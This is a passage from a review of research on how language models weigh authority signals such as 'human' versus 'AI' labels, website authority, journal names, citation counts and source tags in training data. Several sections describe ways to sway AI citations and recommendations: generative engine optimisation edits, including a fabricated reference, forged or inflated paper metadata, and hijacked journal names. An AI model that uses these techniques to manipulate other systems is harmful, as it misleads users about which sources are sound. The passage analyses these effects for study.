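| GPT-4 | 74.0% | 70.6% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

In each case, the other nine documents carried the opposite label. All three models cited the right document more often when it was labeled as human-written. The accuracy of their answers changed much less, and GPT-4's was slightly higher with the AI label. Earlier studies had found that models tend to prefer text written by language models when nothing indicates the author, so a label can work against a preference for the writing itself.

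The researchers repeated the test with invented personal names instead of the word "human", to which real documents are closer. The models still favoured documents with a person's name over those labelled as AI-written, though in some cases by less. For Llama 3, the 8-point gap in the table shrank to 1.6 points. The prompt also told the models that machines had written some of the documents, which could have made them more careful. None of the names belonged to a known expert, so the test provides little evidence about whether models would trust a famous author more than an obscure one. Only one document contained the answer, so the models never had to choose between rival answers.

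Not all models prefer human sources. When Schuster and colleagues attributed one table to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant", smaller models tended to favor the assistant's table and larger ones the user's. The exceptions were the Gemma models, which always favored the user's table.

### Can models tell which websites have authority?

A model can only give a good source extra weight if it can recognise one. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested this with 10,000 web domains taken from records of real searches. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the one by Khurana and colleagues.) Five fairly small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families ranked domains by authority, usually from the name alone. The researchers compared these rankings with PageRank, a score devised by Google that rates a site highly if many other sites link to it, especially ones with high scores themselves.

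The models' rankings matched PageRank fairly well. Qwen3-32B did best, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It picked the higher of two sites 99% of the time when they were at least five levels apart on the ten-level scale, but only 37% of the time when they were no more than two levels apart, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Something systematic must explain that low figure, perhaps a tendency to choose the site in one position, or judgments of authority that differ from PageRank's.

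When models ranked whole lists, adding text from the sites lowered the correlations. One correlation for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues suggest that the text drew the models' attention to superficial features. But the text usually helped models choose between sites with similar scores, and it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on that task from 37% to 73%.

The value of agreement with PageRank is doubtful, because PageRank measures a site's position in a network of links, not whether its claims are true. The averages for three types of site show the problem.

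| Type of site | Average PageRank (0–9) | Average score from Qwen3-14B | Average score from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Education | 5.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Social media | 6.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

PageRank gives social media sites slightly more authority than government ones, so a model that agreed with it perfectly would be a poor judge of sources. Yao and colleagues treat the models' high scores for government sites as correct and PageRank's lower ones as wrong, noting that the education department of Xinjiang has a PageRank of only 2. But they treat high scores for social media as the models' mistake. Both judgements are reasonable, but they rest on the researchers' own view of which sites deserve trust. Some of the PageRank scores may also be wrong, since Spotify has a score of 0 in the data despite being one of the world's best-known websites. The models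 do score government sites above social media, though for Qwen3-14B the gap is only about half a point.

The benchmark's other measure of authority is less closely related to reliability. It scores basketball players, films and songs by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about them. The instructions to the models define authority as recognition and fame. The correlation between the models' judgments and these scores reached 0.90 for films, so the models can identify famous films, but a film's fame has nothing to do with whether a document is right.

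A final test measured how accurately the model answered 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web documents of mixed authority. In one condition, the model read all ten. In others, it first scored them by relevance or by the authority of their web addresses, then answered from the highest-scoring one.

| Model | All ten documents | Most relevant document | Document from the most authoritative site |
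|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 63.3% |

Choosing by authority improved accuracy in every model, while choosing by relevance reduced it in four of the five. The researchers picked subjects on which poor sources often give plausible wrong answers, so authority would probably help less with ordinary questions. The first column shows that the models did little better than guessing when given all ten documents, even though the prompt included their web addresses. They could recognise the better sites when asked, but they apparently made little use of this when answering. Giving the source more weight would have made the models more accurate in this test.

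### Why relevance won in 2024 and the source won in 2026

Wan and colleagues found that scholarly references made no positive difference, while Schuster and colleagues found that the source had a consistent effect. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different signals. When a passage contains a reference, the model has to work out which statement the cited document supports and how well, whereas a source named in the heading applies to everything below it. The models in Wan and colleagues' 2024 study never saw who had published a passage, so the study can't show that they would have ignored a publisher's name.

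The studies also differed in how much besides the source could influence the model's choice. Two real web pages about aspartame contain different facts and arguments, and one usually addresses the question more directly. Schuster's tables answered the question equally well and were identical except for one detail, so the source was almost the only reason left to prefer one. People likewise rely more on an expert's name when they can't judge the content. Schuster's measure can also detect weaker effects, because it registers any shift in probability, while a win rate changes only when the model's answer does.

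The models in the later study were also newer, which could explain some of the difference. However, Yao and colleagues tested models of a similar age to Schuster's, and those models seem to have made little use of web addresses when reading ten real documents. This suggests that the content of the documents matters more than the age of the model. The evidence is tentative because Yao and colleagues didn't run the same test without the addresses.

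An experiment could settle the matter by using pairs of conflicting real passages, placing a journal's name either beside the text or within it, and varying how directly each passage answers the question. If models usually put relevance first, they may believe the article on the herbal extract even without its DOI or respectable journal, because it states outright that the extract halves the length of a cold. An honest review might spend several paragraphs on the quality of the trials before concluding that the evidence is weak.

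## How references, venue names and citation counts affect which documents are chosen

Search software usually determines which documents a model receives, and the model then selects which of them to use, cite or recommend. In many systems, authority markers have little chance to affect the search, but they can matter a good deal when the model selects from the results, especially if these are academic papers.

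### Retrieval and selection

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, writes the chance that an AI answer cites a page as a product:

P(cited) = P(search runs) × P(page retrieved | search runs) × P(page cited | page retrieved)

Suppose search always runs, a certain page is retrieved 40% of the time, and the model cites it in 20% of those cases. The page is then cited in 8% of answers. Its owner adds references, and the model now cites it 25% of the time when it is retrieved. But the new text matches queries less well, so retrieval falls to 30% and the page is cited in only 7.5% of answers. An experiment that started with the page already in the prompt would have shown its citation rate rising by a quarter.

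Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test that included the search step and used 171,003 documents. In that test, rewriting the body of a page to attract AI citations made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results, and final citations fell by about 6%.

A retriever can use a journal's name only if the developer has indexed it, but scholarly search engines often use such information. Google states that its Scholar rankings are based partly on where a paper appeared, who wrote it and how often other papers have cited it. A model that searches Google Scholar therefore receives results already selected partly by prestige.

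A model's own preferences can also affect the search, because the model often writes the queries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded what four versions of ChatGPT did between a user's question and the answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking issued nearly 12 queries per answer. It used the "site:" command, which limits results to a website that the model names, in 25% of queries in the first round of searching and 55% in later rounds. The study doesn't report which sites these were, but a publisher's reputation could affect which sites the model names before it has read anything.

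### Added references and visibility in AI answers

Website owners have a commercial interest in whether references make AI systems cite a page more often. Most of the research on this question belongs to generative engine optimisation, a field that Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named in *GEO*. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question using the top five Google results, with citations. They then had a language model edit one of the five pages, for instance by adding references, quotations or statistics, and generated the answer again.

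Their main measure is the share of the answer that comes from the edited page, with more weight on sentences near the top:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / total words

A page's score is the sum of the weighted word counts of the sentences that cite it. In a ten-sentence answer, each word counts 0.90 in the first sentence and 0.37 in the last. Aggarwal and colleagues then scale the scores so that those of the five pages add up to 100. An unedited page scored 19.3 on average.

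The study's well-known finding that such edits raise visibility by up to 40% comes from adding quotations, which raised the score to 27.2. Adding references raised it to 24.6, a gain of 27%.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested most of the same edits on a wider range of material, with more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of the six domains involved answering questions, and the other three involved recommending products. They measured whether the model cited the edited document earlier than before. Only three of the 54 combinations of edit and domain produced a statistically significant improvement. Adding references alone produced no significant improvement in any domain, though one of the three improvements came from an edit that combined references with six other changes.

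| Edit | Visibility score in *GEO* | Average change in citation order in *C-SEO Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 0 |
| Add references | 24.6 | 0.03 places later |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 0.02 places later |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 0.26 places later |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 0.09 places earlier |
| Put the document first in the prompt | Not tested | 1.56 places earlier |

The last column is a new calculation, a simple average of the published results for GPT-4o-mini over the six domains.

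Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' different measures, which explains part of it. If an edit leads a model to give a page two sentences instead of one but the model still cites it third, the page's visibility rises while its rank stays the same. They also argue that the position-weighted scores in *GEO* show a general decrease. Those scores are slightly lower than the unweighted ones (24.6 against 24.9 for references), but far above the 19.3 for an unedited page. The studies also used different models and documents, either of which could account for some of the disagreement.

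*GEO* and *C-SEO Bench* both found little or no advantage in adding references over polishing the prose, though neither emphasises this. In *GEO*, references did no better than polishing, which scored 24.7. In *C-SEO Bench*, which tested two models in six domains, references beat polishing in only one of the 12 comparisons. When Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended retail products, every edit moved the document later in the order, including edits that added no new information. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from having a language model rewrite the page. References seem to add little beyond that, which fits Wan and colleagues' finding that references didn't make a passage more persuasive.

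There are other reasons not to assume that the 40% holds generally. Martinez points out that nothing in the procedure ensured the new references were real. One successful edit credited a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group". When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% on average and the top page lost 30%. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, since a page with a small share can double it by gaining a sentence.

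*GEO* includes a test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, in which adding quotations raised visibility by about a fifth. The researchers uploaded the pages as files, so the test doesn't show whether Perplexity would have found them. The table of results also has no figure for references. None of the studies in Martinez's review shows a stable effect of any edit on whether live services find a page.

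Jiang and colleagues' study of ChatGPT shows why a live test would be difficult. They asked 80 questions 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so a page owner who checked once before and once after adding references would learn almost nothing. ChatGPT retrieved about 23 main candidates per run and cited six or seven pages. Pages were more likely to be cited if they appeared in the search results in many runs or had long extracts there. Academic pages had no consistent advantage over news. With GPT-5.5, 49% of academic candidates were cited in at least one run, the highest share of any type of source, but with GPT-5.3 news sites had the highest share. The study did not alter any pages, so these findings are only correlations.

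### Swapping the metadata of academic papers

The evidence of an effect is much stronger for venue names, citation counts and h-indices, which usually reach a model as separate labels, than for references, which are part of a document's text. In the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues, models recommended one of ten papers, and only the metadata changed. The experiment covered 250 research questions on 25 topics in computer science. For each question, the ten papers included three from the top citation tier, three from the middle, two from the bottom and two from 2024 or later.

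In one swap, the researchers exchanged the metadata of two papers. One was from NAACL, a leading language-processing conference, and had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. The other was from a little-known engineering series and had 60 citations and a top author h-index of 7. In a separate condition, the researchers inflated the metadata of middling papers and changed nothing else.

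Swapping changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and inflation changed 21.7%.

| Model | Picks changed by swapping | Picks changed by inflation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 points |
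| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 points |

These rates combine results from a neutral prompt and two prompts that told the model to ignore prestige. With the neutral prompt alone, swapping changed 44.2% of picks, ranging from 21.2% for GPT-5.4 to 73.6% for Llama. Swapping also changed far fewer picks when the topic was attention mechanisms (15.7%) than when it was text summarisation (57.8%).

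Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models ran at their default settings, which include some randomness. Jinadu and colleagues report no test in which they repeated the identical prompt, so the share due to randomness is unknown, but it could be substantial. In Ye and colleagues' study, judges choosing between only two options changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts when nothing else had changed. Martinez reports an audit of search services in which repeat runs changed 9% to 28% of decisions even with the randomness setting at zero, although the services' search indexes may have changed between runs.

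The inflation results put a rough upper limit on this noise. Picks that changed under inflation did so either because of the metadata or by chance, so chance alone should change no more than about 12% of GPT-5.4's picks and 35% of Llama's. (The limit could be too low if inflating a paper made a model's choices more consistent.) The last column of the table is therefore a cautious estimate of the effect of swapping beyond chance. By that estimate, the effect is real in most of the models, but for GPT-5.4 it could be less than half the published figure.

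Which kinds of paper the models picked is better evidence, because random variation alters individual picks without favouring one kind of paper overall. Top-tier papers received 52.1% of recommendations with their own metadata and 32.5% after the swap. Dividing each tier's share by its number of papers gives the average chance of a single paper:

| Tier of the paper's own record | Chance per paper, own metadata | Chance per paper, after the swap |
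|---|---|---|
| Top | 17.4% | 10.8% |
| Middle | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Bottom | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| Recent | 7.7% | 9.2% |

After the swap, the models chose each paper close to 10% of the time, as they would if they picked at random. Something in the titles and abstracts must have favoured the top-tier papers, because models that followed metadata alone would have chosen the bottom-tier papers with top-tier labels more often than the top-tier papers.

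With its own metadata, a top-tier paper was 2.94 times as likely to win as a bottom-tier one, and after the swap it was 1.07 times as likely. If the effects of content (C) and metadata (M) multiply, then C × M = 2.94 and C / M = 1.07, so C is about 1.8 and M about 1.7. By this estimate, prestigious metadata helped a paper nearly as much as the differences in content did. The figure for metadata is probably a little low, since each set had three top-tier papers and only two bottom-tier ones.

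The 1.8 estimate for content could also partly reflect prestige, because models are trained on text about famous papers and may recognise one by its title even after its labels are swapped. The experiment shows that metadata changed which papers the models chose, but because nobody rated which paper best answered each question, it can't show how often the change made the recommendation worse.

### The small gain from inflated metadata

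In the inflation condition, the most relevant to forgery, middling papers received h-indices of 50 to 80, three to five times their actual citations, and elite venues and affiliations. Models chose the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance, while Qwen 2.5 chose them 1.43 times as often as chance.

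The inflated papers' selection rate should be compared with how often the models chose the same papers before inflation, not with random picking. A mid-tier paper with its own metadata had only a 6.9% chance of selection, so even reaching 10% would be a considerable gain. Jinadu and colleagues don't report the rate before inflation. Their description is also inconsistent, because they refer to a single inflated paper in each set of ten, which a random pick would land on 10% of the time, but the 25.6% rate for random picking implies two or three.

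Other results suggest a modest effect. The top tier's share fell only from 52.1% to 49.1%, and the middle tier's rose from 20.8% to 22.8%. Of the picks that changed, 68.2% went to a paper with a higher authority score. But inflation adds high-scoring papers to the list, so even a random change would land on one more often.

This result may differ from the swap's because models compare candidates with one another. The swap took elite labels away from the papers the models had been choosing, while an inflated paper still competed with three top-tier papers that kept theirs. The imaginary article on the herbal extract might therefore gain little from a forged citation record if a search also returned studies from leading medical journals. It might gain more against obscure competitors, but the experiment didn't test that.

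### Which marker counts most

To separate the markers, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which the model saw ten copies of one title and abstract, each with different metadata. They then used a regression to estimate each marker's effect with the others held constant. A rise of one standard deviation in the venue's rank raised the odds of selection by about 24%. The corresponding figures were 18% for the authors' median h-index, and about 10% each for the highest h-index and the citation count. A more prestigious affiliation lowered the odds by about 3%. The researchers combined these estimates with a second statistic to give each marker a weight:

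| Marker | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.353 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.187 |
| Citation count | 0.137 |
| Affiliation | 0.031 |

The calculation ignores the direction of each effect, so affiliation's small positive weight hides the fact that its estimated effect was slightly negative.

The order of the markers was the same in all three models in the pilot, but the models were small (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and the pilot covered only five topics. No one has shown that the order holds for GPT-5.4 or Claude. Computer science also relies unusually heavily on a few well-known conferences. Together, the markers explained very little of which copy the models chose. The regression scored 0.033 on a scale where zero means they explained nothing.

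Affiliation may also have done badly for statistical reasons. Each paper received the score of its most prestigious institution, based on university rankings and a hand-made list of industrial laboratories, which is a cruder measure than a citation count. Researchers at leading institutions also tend to have high h-indices, and the regression attributes to affiliation only what the h-index doesn't already explain.

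The models' own explanations suggest a different order. In the main experiment, about 18% of the justifications mentioned some sign of authority. Citation counts made up 38% of those mentions, and venues less than 3%. The Oslo students in Eika and Sandnes's study showed roughly the opposite pattern, saying that the type of venue mattered to them but responding mainly to citations.

### Journal names and the h5-index

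*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* examines venues in more detail, and chance affects its results less because its twelve models ran with the randomness setting at zero. The researchers had ChatGPT write two paraphrases of a real paper's title and abstract, labelled each with one of 50 journals and conferences, and asked the models which paper belonged on a seminar's reading list. The content was equivalent, so a model with no venue preference would choose each venue about half the times it appeared.

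The models' venue preferences depended on the subject. Papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons when the topic was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. Models likewise preferred ACL for papers on computational linguistics and CVPR, a computer-vision conference, for papers on images. This is sensible, because a medical journal's reviewers are poorly qualified to judge a vision algorithm. In Harris and colleagues' account of expert opinion, the weight of a source also depends on its expertise in the subject.

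Some venues ranked too high. For papers on computational linguistics, the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation. *PNAS*, a prestigious general journal, ranked high in almost every field.

Models expressed much stronger preferences when asked directly which venue publishes better papers than when choosing between papers. If a model ranked 50 venues in a perfectly consistent order, their win rates would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. GPT-4.1 Mini's direct answers had a standard deviation of 29.5 points, so its ranking was almost perfectly consistent, compared with 13.7 points when it chose between papers. Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between stated and actual preferences for newspapers and government agencies.

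In another version, the researchers replaced each venue's name with its h5-index, the h-index of the articles it published in the last five complete years. Models consistently preferred the higher number. They were much less consistent about the credentials of news outlets, and some preferred outlets with fewer followers. A number can therefore influence a model even if the model has no information about the journal, and that number could be made up.

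These preferences aren't necessarily errors. If two papers have the same content, the reader loses nothing by choosing the one from the better journal, whose review may have caught mistakes that an abstract doesn't reveal. The more demanding news test used real articles about 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet for every event. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected, so a source's name can affect the choice even when the documents differ.

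A model's preference for a name can also benefit impostors who use it. The models usually treated similar-looking forms of a source's name alike, but GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and only 53% of the time under its social media handle, @apfactcheck. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on appearance. They tested news outlets and shops, not journals. But a hijacked journal uses exactly the same title as the genuine one, so a model that receives only the title cannot tell them apart.

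### Affiliation in peer review

The near-zero weight for affiliation seems to conflict with research on peer review. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins and colleagues reported an experiment at a computer-science conference in which human reviewers who could see the authors' names were more favourable to papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. In *Prestige over Merit* (2025), Anthony Howell and colleagues adapted the idea to language models, having them act as editors and reviewers for the same manuscripts under randomly assigned author identities. The models were more likely to reject manuscripts credited to less prestigious institutions.

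Jinadu and colleagues' result probably doesn't contradict the assumption that institutional prestige drives bias in language models, although they say it does. A submitted manuscript has no citations and hasn't yet been accepted by a venue, so the authors' institution may be its most conspicuous marker of prestige. A published paper comes with a venue, a citation count and its authors' h-indices, and an affiliation adds little to those. A study could test this explanation by showing the same models the same papers with affiliation alone, and then with all the markers.

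### Choosing a paper and judging a claim

Venue prestige influences which paper a model recommends, but in the citation AuthorityBench it had no consistent effect on whether a model accepted a claim. The tasks differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

The most important difference is probably the question itself. Someone who asks for the best paper on a topic is asking partly about quality, and a venue's standing is relevant to that. Whether a statement is true is a narrower question, and the model may already know the answer. In a list of papers, the label "NeurIPS" also describes the paper being judged, whereas in the AuthorityBench prompts the venue belonged to another document that supposedly supported the claim. Many of those documents were imaginary, and half came from the wrong subject. A famous journal can't lend much support to a claim if the model doubts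 that the cited article exists or is relevant.

Labels also change a choice more easily when the options are close. Suppose that prestigious labels multiply a paper's odds of selection by 1.7, and that a model always picks the option it favours most. If ten papers suit a question almost equally well, the labels will decide which one it picks. If the model is 95% confident that a claim is true, the same multiplier raises its confidence to 97%, which doesn't change its verdict. This can't be the whole explanation, because some models in AuthorityBench got 40% of false claims wrong and must have been unsure about many of them.

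AuthorityBench also differed in presenting one venue at a time. A model that saw a claim with a citation to an obscure journal had no better-known journal to compare it with, whereas a model given a list of ten papers can compare their venues.

Jinadu and colleagues' explanation is that names such as "NeurIPS" often appear near judgements of quality in the text that models learn from. This is plausible, but a related test gave it little support. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* counted how often news outlets' names appeared in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC, yet the models ranked Fox News low and the other two high. Such a count doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, so it rules out only the simplest version of the explanation.

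A direct comparison would give a model the same ten papers with the same metadata in two separate prompts, asking it in one which paper to read and in the other which paper's main finding is most likely to be true. If venue prestige affected only the first answer, the model would be using prestige to recommend papers but not as evidence for their findings. That might still mislead a user who reads only the recommended paper. For example, a hijacked journal's name on the herbal-extract article could lead the model to recommend it over an honest review, even if the name didn't make the model more likely to believe the article.

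## Whether models learn more from scholarly-looking training documents

In controlled training experiments, small models learned more from formal text and from sources that had agreed with the rest of the data. But larger models have learned false claims even from documents that opened with a warning.

### Why training could favour marked documents

To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), a model gives each possibility a probability. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its average error, known as the loss:

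loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

Every token has the same weight, 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. This is true whether the token comes from a medical journal or a forum post, so nothing in the formula makes a model rely more on one source than another.

A preference could still develop, because what a model learns from one document helps it predict others. Suppose that formal articles and chatty posts give different birth dates for many people, and that other documents match the formal articles 80% of the time. A model that ignores style can do no better than give each of the two dates a probability of 50%, for an average error of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). A model that gives the formal article's date a probability of 80% has an average error of 0.72 bits, so training favours it.

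No other probability would give a lower error in this example, so a perfectly trained model would trust formal articles exactly as much as their record justified. But that record reflects how often the articles agree with other documents, not how often they are true, and paper-mill articles that repeat the same false finding would agree with one another closely.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours correct claims over consistent false ones. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided between that solution and every possible error, where 50% would mean no preference. When the wrong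 solutions all followed one false rule, the correct solution's share was 49%. Correct solutions kept a slight advantage over another false rule, with 56%, so consistency isn't the only thing that matters, but training offers little protection against false claims that are consistent with each other.

### Formal style against casual style

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects what a model learns when its training documents contradict each other. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied users as authorities.) They invented 1,000 people, so that the model could not already know anything about them, and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study and an employer.

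Each comparison of two styles used two contradictory sets of facts about every person. The first set appeared in five short biographies in one style, and the second in five in the other style. A newspaper-style biography might begin "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing, China", and a novel-style one "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803".

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, on these biographies. They then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of the two versions:

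preference score for style A = share of test statements for which P(A's version) > P(B's version)

Scientific-report style beat novel style by 61.8% to 38.2% and social media style by 59.1% to 40.9%. It tied with newspaper style.

| Comparison | Average score of the first style | Birth dates only | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
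| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |

The last column is a new calculation from the published scores. It shows that birth dates account for much of the preference, and that for the other facts, scientific style has only a slight advantage over social media.

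The model might have favoured formal biographies because the test statements resembled them, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with statements in the style of a novel. The model still preferred scientific reports to novels, by 64.2% to 35.8%. But the preference was now strongest for a person's subject of study rather than birth dates, so the result for any single fact depends heavily on how the test statement is worded.

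The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese models tested in Chinese, and in the Pythia family it was stronger in larger models. Even when the training documents didn't contradict each other, Llama 2 learned faster from scientific and newspaper styles and answered more accurately after training on them.

Plain wording, rather than trust, may explain that last result. The novel-style biographies surround each fact with ornament, which may make it harder to learn than the same fact stated plainly in a scientific report. The biographies also had no references, DOIs or journal names, so the experiment tests only the weakest of the authority markers.

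### Source names that gain trust by agreeing with other data

Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this with markers the models had not seen before, they began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B.

For some of the fictional people, the researchers added more biographies with no source name. Most of these matched the version from the group A newspaper, in ratios of up to nine to one. For the remaining people, the model saw just one biography from each group and nothing to show which was right.

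The model came to prefer group A's version for these people too. The preference grew as the support became more unequal and was close to zero when both groups had equal support. The effect also appeared with a subtler marker: every biography cited "Global News", and only the volume number, above or below 1,000, showed which group it belonged to. The model had learned which sources to believe from their agreement with other documents, and it might learn to favour a journal's name in much the same way.

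The preference for newspaper style was just as easy to change. It disappeared when the added biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported novels nine to one. Such a preference therefore depends on the training data, and a developer whose data contains many false but formal documents could weaken it without meaning to.

The position of the marker may also matter. When the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography, the model's internal representations did not separate the two groups. A model that reads from left to right processes the facts before it reaches the name. If the same is true of real articles, a journal name or DOI on the first page is more likely to affect what a model learns than a reference list on the last page.

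### Random tags that control learning

In the newspaper experiment, the model saw the reliable sources, their support and the test cases together. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) separated these steps in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* to test whether a source's past reliability changes how a model learns from new text.

The researchers started with questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. Separate documents defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag were always consistent with the questions and answers, and those with the other never were. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions with the same tags but no questions.

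| Step | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, definition | xyz means Cleopatra | abc means Socrates |
| First stage, questions | xyz was a queen, which fits | abc lived in the UK, which doesn't fit |
| Second stage, definition | bgn means Darwin | qwe means Curie |
| Test | Answers about bgn fit Darwin more often | Answers about qwe fit Curie less often |

The difference was small but statistically clear. The tags had no meaning that could explain it. The model made more use of the reliable definitions when answering questions, even though its loss was almost the same for both kinds, so better memorisation doesn't explain the difference either.

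Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned. Their partial explanation is based on how each training example shifts the model's internal settings. After the first stage, the shift from a definition with the reliable tag matched the shift from the corresponding questions more closely, so learning the definition also improved the answers. In the standard version of the experiment, the researchers couldn't recover the tag from the model's internal activity while it answered. This suggests that the tag affects the model during training, and that the model doesn't look up the source later.

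One variation of the experiment resembles a test of forged markers. The researchers made the reliable tag wrong in 5% of cases and the unreliable tag right in 5%. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it had learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable one. The tag's general reliability had outweighed the questions and answers in the training data that contradicted those false definitions.

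When the second stage included a tag the model had never seen, the model did better on the direct question for definitions with the new tag than for those with the reliable one. This is hard to square with a simple account of trust, and the researchers can't explain it. The model may have learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

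This experiment and the one on style are early results from small models, with 2.8 billion and 7 billion parameters in the main tests, and both used artificial data. In both, the effect was stronger in larger models, which would suggest a considerable effect in current ones. Later work supports some of these findings. The 2025 paper *Out-of-Context Abduction* interprets such results as the model inferring how reliable a source is, but it does not include a new test of scholarly markers.

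Researchers later fine-tuned a model on documents that assumed a fact was true, with the fact stated in a "facts" tag before each document (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026). The fine-tuned model found false facts in the tag more convincing than the original model did, but its belief did not hold up when someone argued against it. Training can therefore make a model more likely to believe marked text that it later reads in a prompt.

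### Web addresses before training documents

Developers usually remove information about a document's source before pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, at its beginning. The model did not have to predict the domain. For the last 10% of training, they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them.

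A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained normally on the same amount of text. The normally trained model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so training with the addresses required a third less data.

Better training efficiency doesn't prove that the model learned which sites to trust. An address also indicates what kind of text will follow, so a model given a recipe site's address can predict the next words more easily, whether or not it treats the recipe as reliable. None of the tests required the model to choose between contradictory claims from different sites.

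Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a meaningless string, always using the same string for the same site, and the gain was identical. Showing the model which documents belonged together was therefore enough, without the site's familiar name. Trust could still explain the gain, because a model could learn that documents with a certain string are dependable, as happened with Krasheninnikov's tags. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise its knowledge better.

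The trained model associated web addresses with different kinds of answers. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. With no address, it scored 54.7%. The model may have learned what people on each site tend to write without treating one site as more reliable than the other.

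In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, placing full web addresses, quality scores or topic labels before the documents. Only the addresses helped. When the test prompts included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion. Without the examples, there was almost no difference (46.9% against 46.7%). They also tried the earlier method of removing the addresses near the end of training but could not reproduce its gain.

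If information about a document's quality helps models learn, an explicit quality score should help more than a URL. The scores in that study did not help, but they were rounded to whole numbers, leaving only three levels. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that scores about ten times finer sped up training, as did more detailed topic labels.

| Information before each document | Average score, five worked examples |
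|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7% |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |

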